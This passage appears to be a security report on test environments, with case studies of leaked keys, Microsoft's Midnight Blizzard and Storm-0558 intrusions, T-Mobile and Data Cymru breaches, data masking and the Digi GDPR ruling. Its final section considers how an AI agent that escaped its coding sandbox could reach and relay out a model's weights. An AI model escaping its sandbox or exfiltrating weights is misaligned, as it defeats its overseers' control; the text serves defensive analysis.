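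Meta stresses that only 1% of the stolen data was personal. If this is a share of the volume, it is a poor measure of the harm. Records on 1,500 people at a kilobyte each take up 1.5 MB, and an Amazon key takes up 60 bytes, a negligible percentage of almost any theft. Infobae's *Meta afirma que unos 'hackers' accedieron a su GitHub y expusieron datos* (2026) also reports Meta's statement that much of the apparent personal data was synthetic or anonymised, which could make the real records harder to pick out. This offers little protection, since thieves can look people up or simply send a fraudulent message to every address.

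Multi-factor authentication would not have prevented every recent theft from repositories. In May 2026, attackers stole code from about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. They had tricked an employee into installing a fraudulent code-editor extension, according to FINRA's *Cyber Alert*, a warning from the body that oversees American brokerage firms. An extension like this runs on a computer where the employee may already have logged in, so the attacker may not need to pass the login check. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GitHub immediately started replacing its critical credentials, beginning with those that could do the most damage. Storing fewer credentials in its code would have reduced the number it had to replace.

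Keys still appear in public repositories. In May, Krebs on Security's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (2026) reported that an administrator for the American government's cybersecurity agency had exposed keys to the agency's Amazon cloud.

GitGuardian, which has an interest in alarming its readers, found 28.65 million new credentials in code that people published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The total rose because developers published more code. The number of public commits (saved sets of changes to code) grew by about 43%, so the number of leaked credentials per commit fell by roughly 6%.

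The same caution applies to code written with AI. In 2025, 3.2% of the public commits that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked a credential, compared with 1.5% of all commits. But from April, the Claude Code commits were about twice as long on average, so the rate per line may have been similar. By December, the rate per commit had fallen to about that of human programmers.

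Companies are slow to cancel leaked keys. Each January GitGuardian retests a set of leaked credentials that worked in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026. In that year, then, the owners cancelled fewer than one in ten of the keys that remained. At the same pace it would take them almost eight years to cancel half of the rest. GitGuardian emails the author of a public commit as soon as it detects a key, so ignorance can't explain all of this. The author may have left the company, though, or may not know which programs will stop working if somebody cancels the key. (A working key isn't always dangerous. It may open an empty test account.)

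An engineer's computer can also hold many copies of a single key. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious software packages collected credentials from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different credentials, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the output of earlier builds, so an engineer who removes a key from the code may have seven more copies to find. More than half of the machines were shared systems for building and testing software, which may get less attention because nobody uses them as a personal computer.

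### Keys that query a model and keys that open its weights

GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Part of the increase may come from better searching, because the company added many detectors for AI credentials that year. More importantly, the total doesn't show how many of the credentials could be used to steal a model's weights.

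Companies that sell access to a model give each customer a "query key", which the customer's program sends with every question. The inference server checks the key and returns an answer, while the weights stay on the server. A thief with a query key can run up the customer's bill and, on some services, read files or conversations stored in the account. He can also use the answers to train an imitation of the model. But he can't download the weights, and his access ends when the owner cancels the key.

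If a leaked storage key gives read access to a model's weights, a thief can download them and run the model on his own machines. The intruders at Uber had access for a month, but even a 2 TB file can be copied within hours. An engineer who leaks a key in the evening and cancels it the next morning may therefore be too late.

GitGuardian's count of leaked AI keys included 113,000 for the paid service of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone can download them without a key. The leaked keys can cost DeepSeek's customers a lot of money, but they are almost no evidence of how well a developer of closed models guards its weights.

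GitGuardian's AI category can also miss the most important keys, those that give access to model weights. If a developer saves checkpoints in ordinary cloud storage, as Uber did with its backups, the key looks like any other cloud key, and a scanner is unlikely to label it as an AI credential. Among the credentials that GitGuardian's software could not link to a particular provider, data storage was the largest identified purpose, at 29%, compared with about 4% for AI. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of those storage keys give access to anything valuable, let alone model weights.

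Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models, issues tokens that may let their holder query models, download private ones, or both, depending on the permissions the owner chose. A key to a service for tracking training experiments may give access only to charts of a model's progress, or also to checkpoints if the team saves them there. Security staff therefore have to check a leaked key's permissions, not just its provider, to tell what a thief could take.

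In 2025 Wiz, a security company that sells protection against leaked keys, looked for them at 50 leading private AI companies. It reported that 65% had leaked credentials on GitHub that it could verify. Its search included places that ordinary scans often miss, such as deleted copies of repositories. One leaked Hugging Face token served as a storage key, giving access to about a thousand private models, though a private model can be anything from a small experiment to a company's main product. The 65% counts companies that leaked any verified credential, so the share that exposed weights must be smaller, and may be much smaller.

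An engineer's task determines which key she needs. If she writes a program that sends a model ten thousand test questions, a query key is enough, and leaking it would probably cost her employer some money and take an afternoon to deal with. If her program loads a checkpoint onto a research machine, it needs permission to read the weights. If she pastes a long-lived key with that permission into the code, anyone who gets into the repository may be able to download the model without using the research machine.

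## Test and debugging systems as a way into production

Uber's intruders used a key in the code to access the stored backups directly. Other intruders have started in a test system that held little worth stealing and used its connections to reach a system with valuable data.

The shop's test server needs logins, permissions and a network connection even if it contains only invented customers, and any of these can provide a way into the live database. The test and live servers may share an administrator password. An account created to test the login page may still give access to the company network years later. An engineer may have let the test website read live orders for an afternoon and never withdrawn the permission. The firewall may still allow connections for a data refresh that stopped long ago. If a live program crashes, the file an engineer copies to a debugging machine may contain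 the program's password.

Let $p_0$ be the chance that thieves break into the live database directly within a year, $p_i$ the chance that they break into test server *i*, and $c_i$ the chance that they then find a working route from that server to the live database. If all of these are independent, the chance that thieves reach the live database is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p_0)\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i c_i)$$

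This example again assumes a 0.5% chance of a direct break-in and a 2% chance of a break-in at each of ten test servers. If half of the intruders on a test server find a route to the live database, the risk to that database is about 10.0%, twenty times what it would be without the test servers. Replacing every real record on the test servers leaves the risk at 10.0%, because the formula doesn't depend on the data they hold. If only one intruder in a hundred finds a route, the risk falls to 0.7%.

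### A test program that could open Microsoft's email

On 12 January 2024 Microsoft detected intruders in its corporate systems. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They had first entered through an old test tenant. A tenant is one organisation's separate area of a cloud service, with its own users and administrators, and a large company may have several.

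Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) explains that the group of that name got in by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Few guesses per account avoid triggering a lockout, which might come after ten wrong ones. The group was even more cautious and made few attempts on a limited number of accounts. It also sent its traffic through home internet connections, so there was no single suspicious address to block. One guess was right, and that account did not require multi-factor authentication.

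The password gave access only to the test tenant. But the group found an old test application that used OAuth and had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. OAuth is a standard that lets a program access data with its own permissions, without a user's password. Microsoft doesn't explain how the group took control of the application. A common method is to add a new credential to the application's registration, which an administrator of the tenant where it is registered can do. Anyone with the credential can then act as the application wherever it has permissions.

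The group created more OAuth applications and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment. It then used the old test application to give the new applications a role that allows access to mailboxes. With that role, the applications could log in to the company's email service and collect messages.

The test application could therefore grant access to corporate email, which very few programs need to do. Microsoft hasn't said what the application was for or why it had such broad rights. Someone may have given it those rights to make a test work and forgotten to revoke them.

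According to TechTarget's *Microsoft*, the access began in November 2023, so the group had between 43 and 72 days before Microsoft detected it. The group reached a very small percentage of the company's email accounts, including accounts of senior leaders.

Microsoft says that if the same team set up the tenant today, company policy would make multi-factor authentication mandatory. With it, a guessed password alone would probably not have let the intruders in. But the application would still have had its rights, and anyone who got into the tenant another way could have used them. Changing the password after the break-in would not have locked the intruders out, because their new applications had their own credentials.

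Microsoft traced the attack through the logs of its email service. It now advises other companies to review the rights of every user and program, especially identities that nobody recognises or uses any more. If a program needs to read email, its owner can limit it to specific mailboxes. A network diagram won't reveal this kind of problem, because the test tenant was linked to the corporate environment by a permission.

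### Two labs at T-Mobile

In August 2021 the American telephone company T-Mobile discovered that an intruder had taken customer data. *In the Matter of T-Mobile US, Inc* (2024) describes the intruder's route. It is a settlement between T-Mobile and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, and it covers this theft and three later ones. T-Mobile and the FCC still disagree about whether the company broke any rule or standard of care.

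The intruder appears to have studied T-Mobile's systems for months before imitating a legitimate connection to a piece of telecommunications equipment and entering a lab environment through it. The FCC doesn't describe the purpose of the lab, but telephone companies usually use labs to test equipment. The intruder guessed the passwords of some servers and moved across the network to a second lab. There, the intruder used more scanning and password spraying to get into other environments, which contained database backups.

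The backups made this a very large theft. The intruder obtained the names, addresses, birth dates, Social Security numbers and driver's licence numbers of 7.8 million current customers and about 40 million former and prospective ones. The intruder also took smaller sets of data on millions of others. The total was 76.6 million people, according to T-Mobile's class action settlement.

Equipment in a lab has to accept connections so that engineers can test it, and its passwords may be simple because several people share them. Both would have mattered less if T-Mobile's labs had been isolated, but the intruder could try passwords on one group of machines after another. The FCC's description leaves unclear how many of the connections between these groups the company had intended to allow.

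The FCC also doesn't say whether the backups were in production or in another test environment. Either is possible, since companies also restore backups on test machines. If they were in a test environment, T-Mobile had also guarded copies of production data poorly; otherwise, the labs were only a way into production.

T-Mobile agreed to pay a $15.75 million penalty and to spend the same amount on security over two years. It must take reasonable steps to separate production from non-production environments, to reduce the risk of unauthorised movement "into or out of" them. It must also allow only the openings the business needs in the firewalls between parts of its network, and regularly scan any firewall between production and non-production for weaknesses. From the third year it must record the business purpose of each new opening, which should help somebody decide later whether to close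 it.

Under a separate rule in the settlement, T-Mobile may not keep customer data in test systems permanently, and if it keeps the data there for an extended period it must, where circumstances permit, add safeguards such as closer monitoring. But the rule covers only what American law calls customer proprietary network information, such as the number of lines on an account, so it doesn't apply to a file that contains only names and Social Security numbers. Very few of the people affected in 2021 lost customer proprietary network information.

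The same definition may narrow the rule on separation. The settlement defines "T-Mobile Network" as systems that collect, process or store this customer information, and it excludes the parts that support wireless service. Read literally, the definition leaves out a lab with no customer information. T-Mobile would still have to protect the production side of any connection to that lab, but not necessarily the lab itself, even though an intruder could start there.

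### A test account without a test system

Data Cymru helps Welsh councils and other public bodies use data. In January 2012 its IT supplier, Ogi Networks, created an account called "Test2" on its network with the password "Password1". Heaton, an IT consultant, writes in the post *Your IT provider made the account. You both got the reprimand* (2026) that Ogi wanted to check that logins worked before it moved the real users across. The account was still there more than 12 years later.

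On 1 November 2024, attackers entered the network through Test2, took 42 GB of data and encrypted 182.7 GB in a ransomware attack. The stolen data came from two projects supporting children and families and included personal information on 3,300 people, most of them children. Nation.Cymru's *Two Welsh organisations reprimanded after cyber-attack exposed children’s information* reports that the ICO, the British regulator, reprimanded both organisations in October 2026.

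Test2 was an account on the real network, so there was no test database to mask or test server to isolate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Children’s Data Stolen After Ransomware Attack Compromises ‘Password1’* reports that the attackers took data from a file server, a database server and the primary domain controller, which checks logins for the whole network.

How the attackers moved between machines is slightly less certain. Nation.Cymru reports that the local administrator accounts on three affected systems had kept the same password for more than 12 years, which could mean that nobody had changed the passwords or that all three systems shared one. Heaton says they shared one, which would have let the attackers use one server's password on the other two. The ICO's advice to give each system its own administrator credentials is consistent with his account.

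Data Cymru had introduced stricter password rules at some point, but the Test2 account's password was never checked against them. This gap is common because systems normally store a scrambled form of each password, which doesn't show its length or whether it includes a digit. They can only apply a new rule when somebody chooses a new password, and nobody was going to do that for an unused account. Data Cymru would have had to force a password change on every account, or delete the ones it didn't need.

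Data Cymru reviewed its accounts, but not on a schedule, and the reviews didn't cover the whole directory. Ogi didn't regularly audit the accounts it had created. The two organisations had no clear written record of who should monitor the accounts, so each could easily have assumed the other was doing it. The ICO blamed both, because Ogi had made the account and Data Cymru could have told Ogi to remove it at any time.

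The ICO found that Test2 had either stayed active since 2012 or been reactivated by accident before the attack. If it was reactivated, disabling it had not been enough. A disabled account can keep its old password and permissions, and a single mistake makes them work again. Deleting the account removes that risk.

Eastern Eye's *Thousands of children’s details exposed after hackers used the password ‘Password1’* reports Ogi's statement that the two organisations reviewed the network's accounts and disabled those no longer needed in the first week after the attack. Neither organisation had to pay a fine. The Welsh Local Government Association, which merged with Data Cymru in 2025, says there is no evidence that anyone has misused the stolen data or shared it further.

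### What a crash dump contains

A program keeps the data it is working on in memory, and the data are normally lost when the program stops. If the program crashes, the operating system can save some or all of that memory to a file called a crash dump. An engineer can open the file in a debugger, a tool for examining programs, to see which instruction failed and what values the program was using. In the shop's voucher crash, she might find the surname with the apostrophe this way without copying the customer database.

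The dump can contain anything else that was in memory at that moment. A program that logs in to a database has had the password in memory, and one that decrypts customer records has had the key and some of the decrypted records there too. Encryption on disk doesn't help, because the program has to work with the readable values. (For the same reason, a dump from a machine running an AI model could contain some or all of its weights.)

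Engineers can make dumps safer by saving less data in them. A small dump may include only the failed instruction and the values around it, which is enough to diagnose many faults but not all. Software can also delete known credentials from a dump, or search the finished file for anything that looks like a key. Both methods can miss a key, because the program may have copied it elsewhere in memory and because a key can look like any other string of random bytes. A key may also take up only a few kilobytes of a 64 GB dump.

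Guidance on personal data doesn't fully cover this problem. The AEPD quotes advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor that engineers who need real personal data for debugging should get authorisation, and that their organisation should record both the approval and what they do. But an engineer can only ask permission to use data she knows about, and she may not know that a crash dump contains a signing key. Recording debugging work is still useful, because the record may be the only way to find out later who opened the file.

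### Storm-0558 and the missing crash dump

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the American government set up to investigate major cyber incidents, described the group as affiliated with China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

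The group had one of Microsoft's signing keys. After a user logs in, Microsoft's login system issues a token, a short file that identifies the user, and signs it with the key, which is a secret number. The email service checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the key can sign a token for any user it covers, without knowing the user's password or passing a second login check. Microsoft had made this key for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software meant that the email service also accepted tokens that the group had forged with it for organisations' accounts.

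In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the group might have got the key. A signing system had crashed in April 2021. The crash dump should not have included the key, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the order of events) left it in. Microsoft's checks missed the key, and staff followed normal procedure and moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 later compromised the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft said it no longer had logs that could show the group taking the file, but called this the most probable route.

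On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that "operational errors" had let the key leave the secure signing environment and that the group had then reached it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineer's account. According to the review board, Microsoft had admitted to the board in November 2023 that the September post was inaccurate, but corrected it only after repeated questions. The crash dump explanation is technically plausible, and people still often repeat it as fact.

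The board concluded that Microsoft, after considering 46 hypotheses, did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It is well established that the group used the key to forge tokens, but no published evidence shows that the key was ever in a crash dump or in the debugging environment, or that the group stole it from that environment. The 2021 compromise of an engineer's account makes the debugging route more likely, but the board wrote that Microsoft had no specific evidence linking the compromise to the later theft of email.

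The missing dump doesn't refute the original account, since somebody could have deleted the file in the two years before anyone looked for it. But the absence of the file and the logs doesn't support the company's theory either. Storm-0558 is therefore good evidence of the harm a stolen signing key can do, but only weak evidence that such keys leak through crash dumps.

The key's age mattered regardless of how the group obtained it. Microsoft created it in 2016. According to the board, the company stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a major outage, so the key still worked in 2023. If Microsoft had cancelled the key in 2022, a copy left in a file from 2021 would have been useless for forging new tokens.

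### What removing the real data would have changed

The four cases involve different combinations of the three failures: unprotected production copies, exposed credentials, and test systems that give access to other systems.

| Case | Failure | Would removing real data from the test system have prevented the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight Blizzard | A way in, through a test application's permissions | No, because the stolen messages were in the corporate email service |
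| T-Mobile | A way in, through two labs, and possibly an unprotected production copy | Only if the backups were in a test system |
| Data Cymru | A way in, through an account left over from a test | No, because the account was on the real network |
| Storm-0558 | An exposed credential, if Microsoft's hypothesis is right | Not by replacing customer records, because the group used a signing key |

Weak or guessable passwords helped the intruders in the first three cases, whereas Uber's engineers left a key in code. An intruder could guess "Password1" without finding it in a file. A scanner that searches code for credentials would have missed it, but a list of every account and what it could access would have included Test2.

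Removing real data can make this problem worse if staff then guard the test system less carefully. Some official rules encourage this by basing a test system's protection on the sensitivity of the live data it contains. By that measure alone, an empty test tenant with access to corporate email needs hardly any protection. Suppose the shop's engineers replace all the real records on the ten test servers, feel safer, and stop installing security updates promptly. If the chance of a break-in then doubles to 4% per server, the risk to the live database rises from 10.0% to 18.7%.

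## Replacing real data in test copies

Replacing the real records on a test server protects the people in those records, but it leaves the server's connections to production open. If Kiddicare had filled its test website with invented customers, the thieves could not have used the stolen data to text real ones. Engineers can mask a copy of the production data or generate synthetic records. They will often need more than one method, because each makes the data unsuitable for some tests.

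### Six treatments of one customer

Suppose the shop's customer 4711 is Nora O'Brien, and the orders table shows that customer 4711 bought a kettle. After each treatment, the test database might contain the following:

| Treatment | Customers table | Orders table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4711, Nora O'Brien | 4711, kettle |
| Deletion of fields | 4711, (blank) | 4711, kettle |
| Random substitution | 8302, Jane Hill | 1956, kettle |
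| Consistent substitution | 8302, Jane Hill | 8302, kettle |
| Tokenisation | T-58QX, T-9MLC | T-58QX, kettle |
| Subsetting | 4711, Nora O'Brien, or no row | 4711, kettle, or no row |
| Synthetic records | 5001, Tom D'Souza | 5001, lamp |

Deleting the name is simple, but software may reject a customer without one, and a test of the address labels will have no name to print. The name may also appear in other fields, such as a note that reads "Mrs O'Brien rang about the kettle". Emptying the name column leaves that note unchanged, and other kinds of masking can miss it too.

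Random substitution replaces each value with a new realistic one every time it appears. The pages look right, but the links between records break. For example, an order for a kettle may now belong to customer 1956, who may not exist. The method is good enough for a table that the software uses on its own, but it can't be used to test an order history.

Consistent substitution always gives the same original value the same replacement, so a kettle order still links to the customer who bought it. But it also preserves patterns. If the program replaces surnames this way, the most common replacement stands for the most common real surname, which a thief can guess.

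Tokenisation replaces a value with a random token and stores the pair in a separate database called the vault. An authorised program can exchange the token for the original, which is useful if the shop has to refund a real card. Tokens may fail the software's format checks unless they have the same format as the originals. The vault is one more copy of the real values, so the shop has to guard it as carefully as the production database.

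The customers in a subset are real, so the shop still has to mask their records. Tests on a small copy can also miss rare faults. If one customer in 10,000 triggers a fault, a random subset of 10,000 customers has a 37% chance of containing no such customer.

Synthetic records can come from rules that engineers write or from a statistical model of the real data. Rule-based records describe no real people, but they include only the unusual cases the engineers thought of. A statistical model can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, but it may also reproduce a rare real record almost exactly, so somebody has to compare its output with the real data. The AEPD thinks synthetic data can replace personal data in many, but not all, development tests, and notes that some tools for generating it are free.

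Some products leave the stored values unchanged and hide them only when a user queries the database. ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, calls this dynamic masking (ISO/IEC, 2022). It limits what testers see, but it doesn't protect the data if someone steals the database file. The standard also advises organisations to check that their masking worked, which the Singapore Land Authority apparently didn't do before its "anonymised" dataset was stolen.

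### Recovering an identity number from its hash

Engineers often use a hash function for consistent substitution. It turns any value into a string of fixed length, always gives the same output for the same input, and is impractical to reverse. But if there are few enough possible inputs, a thief can hash them all and recover the original values by comparing the results with those in the test copy.

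Suppose the shop stores identity numbers in Singapore's format, which has a prefix letter, seven digits and a check letter. The check letter follows from the other characters, so there are only $10^7$, or 10 million, possible numbers for each prefix. The thief hashes them all and looks up the stolen hashes in the resulting list. At a million hashes a second, which an ordinary laptop can manage, the list takes

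$$\frac{10^7\ \text{numbers}}{10^6\ \text{numbers per second}} = 10\ \text{seconds}$$

The same list then works for every customer with that prefix.

To prevent this attack, ISO/IEC recommends adding a salt, an extra value that the program mixes into the input. This may not be enough if each hash has its own salt stored next to it, as is usual in systems that store passwords. A thief who takes both can still recover any one identity number in 10 seconds. The thief has to start again for each customer, so a million customers require $10^{13}$ hashes, but a graphics processor that computes a billion hashes a second would finish in less than three hours. Separate salts also break the links between tables, because the same identity number no longer gives the same hash.

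A secret key solves both problems. The program mixes the same key into every hash, so the tables still match, but the thief can't hash an identity number without the key. How hard the attack is now depends on the key's length, not on the seven digits. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and trying them all at a billion a second would take around $10^{22}$ years.

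If the key is on the test server, though, a thief can take it along with the hashes and again reverse them in 10 seconds. The University of Copenhagen had a similar problem when a single attack compromised both its encrypted identity numbers and the means of decrypting them. ISO/IEC advise organisations to protect the means of reversing the masking and keep it separate from the masked data. The simplest arrangement is to run the masking program on the production side and send only its output to the test server. Pasting the key into the program's code would repeat Uber's mistake.

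Testers may still want to find a masked customer by her real number. A service on the production side can do the lookup for them, but an intruder on the test server could use it to look up all 10 million numbers and build the same list. The service therefore needs a daily limit on lookups. With a limit of 100, building the full list would take about 274 years.

Hashes also have the wrong form. The test website accepts only seven digits between two letters, so it will reject a string of 64 characters. The program could use the keyed hash to choose seven new digits, but with a million customers and 10 million possible numbers, about 50,000 pairs of customers would share a number. Format-preserving encryption, which also needs a secret key, avoids this by giving each number its own replacement in the same format.

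### Date of birth, postcode and sex

Even when every replaced value is safe, masking can also fail because the values left unchanged can identify people. Suppose the shop removes names, addresses and identity numbers but keeps each customer's date of birth, postcode and sex, because the voucher page uses them. The thief has another list that includes names, perhaps an electoral roll or data from an earlier breach, and looks for people who match on those details.

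Let a postcode have $N$ residents, and let $C$ be the number of equally likely combinations of birth date and sex. The chance that a given resident shares her combination with nobody else in the postcode is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^{N-1}$$

With 5,000 residents and birth dates spread over 80 years, $C$ is about $80 \times 365 \times 2 = 58{,}400$, and the chance is 92%. The copy contains no names, but if the thief's list is complete, he can match most of the records to names.

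| Birth information in the copy | Combinations with sex | Residents with a unique combination |
|---|---|---|
| Full date | 58,400 | 92% |
| Month and year | 1,920 | 7% |
| Year | 160 | Almost none |

These postcodes are invented, and real ages aren't spread evenly. A 97-year-old man may be the only man in his postcode born that year, so he could be identified even if the copy gives just his year of birth. Everyone is easier to identify in smaller postcodes.

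Keeping only the year would solve most of the problem in this example, and few tests need the day. If the software requires a full date, the program can shift each one by a random number of days. If the shop sells anything with an age limit, the test copy should still include some customers just above and below 18. But the order history can also single people out. A neighbour who saw the kettle and two garden chairs arrive on a certain day may be able to find Nora O'Brien's record and read everything else she has bought. ISO/IEC warn about this kind of indirect identification and advise organisations to consider all the data elements together, so an engineer can't approve a masking plan one column at a time.

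### The Digi judgment

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may copy real data to fix a fault but can't keep the copy afterwards. The main ruling is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság*, which the EU's Court of Justice delivered on 20 October 2022.

Digi is a large Hungarian internet and television provider. In April 2018, after a server failure, it copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors. It finished the work but forgot to delete the copy. On 23 September 2019, an ethical hacker (someone who looks for security faults to report them) told Digi that he had gained access to data on about 322,000 people and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the weakness, deleted the test database and notified the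 Hungarian data protection authority two days later.

The authority fined Digi 100 million forints, around €248,000, for breaking two principles of the GDPR. Purpose limitation bars companies from using personal data in ways incompatible with their reason for collecting it. Under storage limitation, they may not keep identifiable data longer than they need it. Digi challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the two principles.

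The ruling favoured Digi on purpose limitation. The company had collected the data to conclude and carry out subscription contracts. It argued that the test database served the same purpose, while the authority argued that testing and correcting errors was a separate one. The CJEU treated testing and correcting errors as the copy's purpose, but found a specific link between that purpose and the contracts, because errors in the subscriber database can disrupt the service that customers pay for. Customers could also reasonably expect their data to be used this way. Purpose limitation therefore doesn't rule out a test copy as long as its use is compatible with the original purpose. The Court left the final assessment to the judges in Budapest.

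The Court ruled against Digi on storage time. A company has to erase a test copy once it has finished the tests and corrections, and it must be able to show that it kept the data only for as long as necessary. Digi said that it had failed to delete the database through an oversight, but the Court considered this irrelevant.

According to Halász, in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court then annulled the finding on purpose limitation and upheld the one on storage limitation. In June 2023 the authority set a new fine of 80 million forints. The authority also took other failings into account, so the amount doesn't show what the fine would have been for the forgotten test copy alone. The weakness on Digi's website had been publicly known and fixable for nine years, and Digi hadn't tested the site's security or adequately encrypted the data. The same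 weakness also exposed a database of newsletter subscribers, which masking the test database would not have protected.

The ruling may not extend to every test copy. Digi was repairing a service that its customers already had, and the link to customers' contracts could be weaker if a company copies data to develop a new product. The CJEU also noted that nothing in the case file suggested the data were sensitive, so a copy of medical records might be harder to justify. And it didn't decide whether Digi could have used masked data or fewer customers' data instead.

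Guidelines from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which the AEPD quotes, are stricter on that last point. Under them, the EU's own institutions should use artificial or altered data where possible. If careful analysis shows that a test wouldn't be valid with such data, the institution must record which real data it will use, keep them to a minimum and add safeguards. It may use special categories of data, such as health records, only with the explicit consent of the people concerned.

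### Current rules on live data in testing

Companies that handle payment cards must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. American federal agencies use the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which covers live data in control SA-3(2). ISO/IEC 27002 is guidance that any organisation can adopt. All three permit real data in test systems under some conditions, but their defaults differ.

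| Rule | Data covered | Starting position | Conditions for using real data | Deletion after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, 6.5.5 | Live card numbers | Prohibited | The test system belongs to the protected card network and meets all applicable requirements | Not mentioned |
| NIST, SA-3(2) | Any live data | Permitted with approval | The organisation documents and controls the use, and protects the test system at the level of the data | Not mentioned |
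| ISO/IEC 27002, 8.31 and 8.33 | Sensitive information | Advised against | Equivalent controls, a separate authorisation for each copy, a log, and removal or masking of sensitive values | Immediately |

An earlier version of the card industry's rule, quoted in Cloudaware's *Live PANs are not used in pre-production environments*, banned live card numbers from testing and development without exception. The current rule allows them if the test system meets the same long list of requirements as the systems that process payments. Meeting those requirements is expensive, which gives companies a good reason to use test numbers instead.

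The PCI Security Standards Council points out that banks often reissue an expired card with the same number and a new expiry date, so a company has to confirm that the old card numbers in its test data can no longer be used for payments. But requirement 6.5.5 covers only card numbers. The Kiddicare thieves took no payment details, so the requirement would have allowed everything they took to be on the test website.

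NIST covers all live data but lets the organisation decide whether the risk is acceptable. It recommends dummy data to reduce the risk but does not require it. Of the three, only ISO/IEC include a deletion deadline in their text on test data, and theirs matches the Digi judgment most closely. An organisation could follow the PCI or NIST rule exactly, keep a copy for 17 months as Digi did, and still break European law.

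Under both PCI DSS and the NIST catalogue, a test system can need protection even if it holds no real data. PCI DSS separately requires access controls between test and production systems, whatever data the test systems hold. NIST's SA-3(1) calls for protection in proportion to the risk, which would cover an empty test tenant with access to corporate email.

### Faults that appear only with real data

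Developers rightly object that some faults appear only with real data. ISO/IEC accept that system tests can require large volumes of data as close as possible to real data. If the apostrophe in O'Brien crashes the voucher page and the masking program changes the name to Hill, the engineer can't reproduce the crash. She could set the program to preserve punctuation, but only if she already suspected that punctuation was causing the fault.

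The engineer can use a short-lived copy under production controls. She requests the records of the thirty customers who saw the crash and gives her reason, and the person responsible for the data approves this one copy. She then works on a machine with the same access restrictions and logs as production, and a program deletes the records after three days unless somebody renews the approval. If the machine is as safe as production, with the 0.5% annual risk of theft from the earlier examples, the risk over three days is about 0.004%. A copy with an annual risk of 2% that stays on a neglected server for 17 months has a risk of about 2.8%, roughly 700 times as high. Its theft may also expose a million people instead of thirty.

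The deletion has to be automatic because people forget, as Digi's staff did. The approval also has to be quick. If it takes a week while the voucher page is losing sales, an engineer who can dump the database herself will be tempted to.

Once she has traced the fault to the apostrophe, she can add an invented person with an apostrophe in his name to the permanent test data. The team can then test every later version of the voucher page with that record and no longer needs the thirty real ones. The synthetic data become more useful as the team adds a record for each fault it finds, but they can't cover faults that nobody has met or imagined.

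Masking works because most tests need the form of the data, not its facts. The voucher page has to handle a surname with an apostrophe, an order that refers to an existing customer, and a million rows without slowing down. None of these tests depends on whether Nora O'Brien exists or ever bought a kettle. Other tests need the facts. The shop can't measure how well its software detects fraud if the purchases are invented, and it has to look at the real records to confirm that a move to a new database preserved them all. Random numbers can likewise stand in for a model's weights if an engineer only wants to check that a server can load a file of the right size.

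## Which AI development tasks load the full weights

When an AI agent fixes a bug, its commands, such as opening a file or running a test, usually run in a sandbox on a separate machine from the model's weights. The weights are on an inference server, which may be in another building or country. After each command, a controlling program sends the output to the inference server, where the model computes the next command. The two machines exchange little more than text, and the weights stay on the server. Escaping the sandbox therefore does not by itself give access to the weights.

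### Sandboxes and inference servers

Most sandboxes have far too little memory to run the model that works in them. Poolside, a developer of coding models, gives typical sizes in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). The larger model, M.1, has 225.8 billion parameters, or about 452 GB at two bytes each. Poolside tests it in sandboxes with 8 GB of memory, or 48 GB for one demanding benchmark.

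Training systems for coding agents separate the model from the sandbox in slightly different ways. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), the program that controls the agent runs inside the sandbox, and a relay passes its requests to an inference server. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that keeps both the model and the controlling program outside the sandbox, and doesn't give the sandbox a credential for the system that manages the surrounding machines.

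An agent that escapes its sandbox may reach the host machine, the other sandboxes on it, and anything the host can connect to. To steal weights, it still needs a route to a server or store that has them, and usually a credential, much like an intruder on the shop's test server. If it has a route, the sandbox's small memory offers little protection, because a program can relay a 2 TB file in small pieces.

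In some setups, an agent that escaped its sandbox would have direct access to the weights. For example, a developer might run sandboxes on the spare processors of its inference servers. The weights may also be part of the task, as when an agent gets a copy of a model to fine-tune or make faster.

A weakness in a shared service can affect several kinds of work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single service that supplies sandboxes for training, evaluation and synthetic data. Its engineers first isolated the sandboxes with gVisor, software that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system, and later moved some into small virtual machines.

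The word "checkpoint" can cause confusion. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) uses it for a saved copy of a sandbox's disk, from which engineers can start a new sandbox. Such a file contains no weights unless somebody put them in the sandbox.

### Eight common tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. An endpoint is the network address where an inference server accepts requests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

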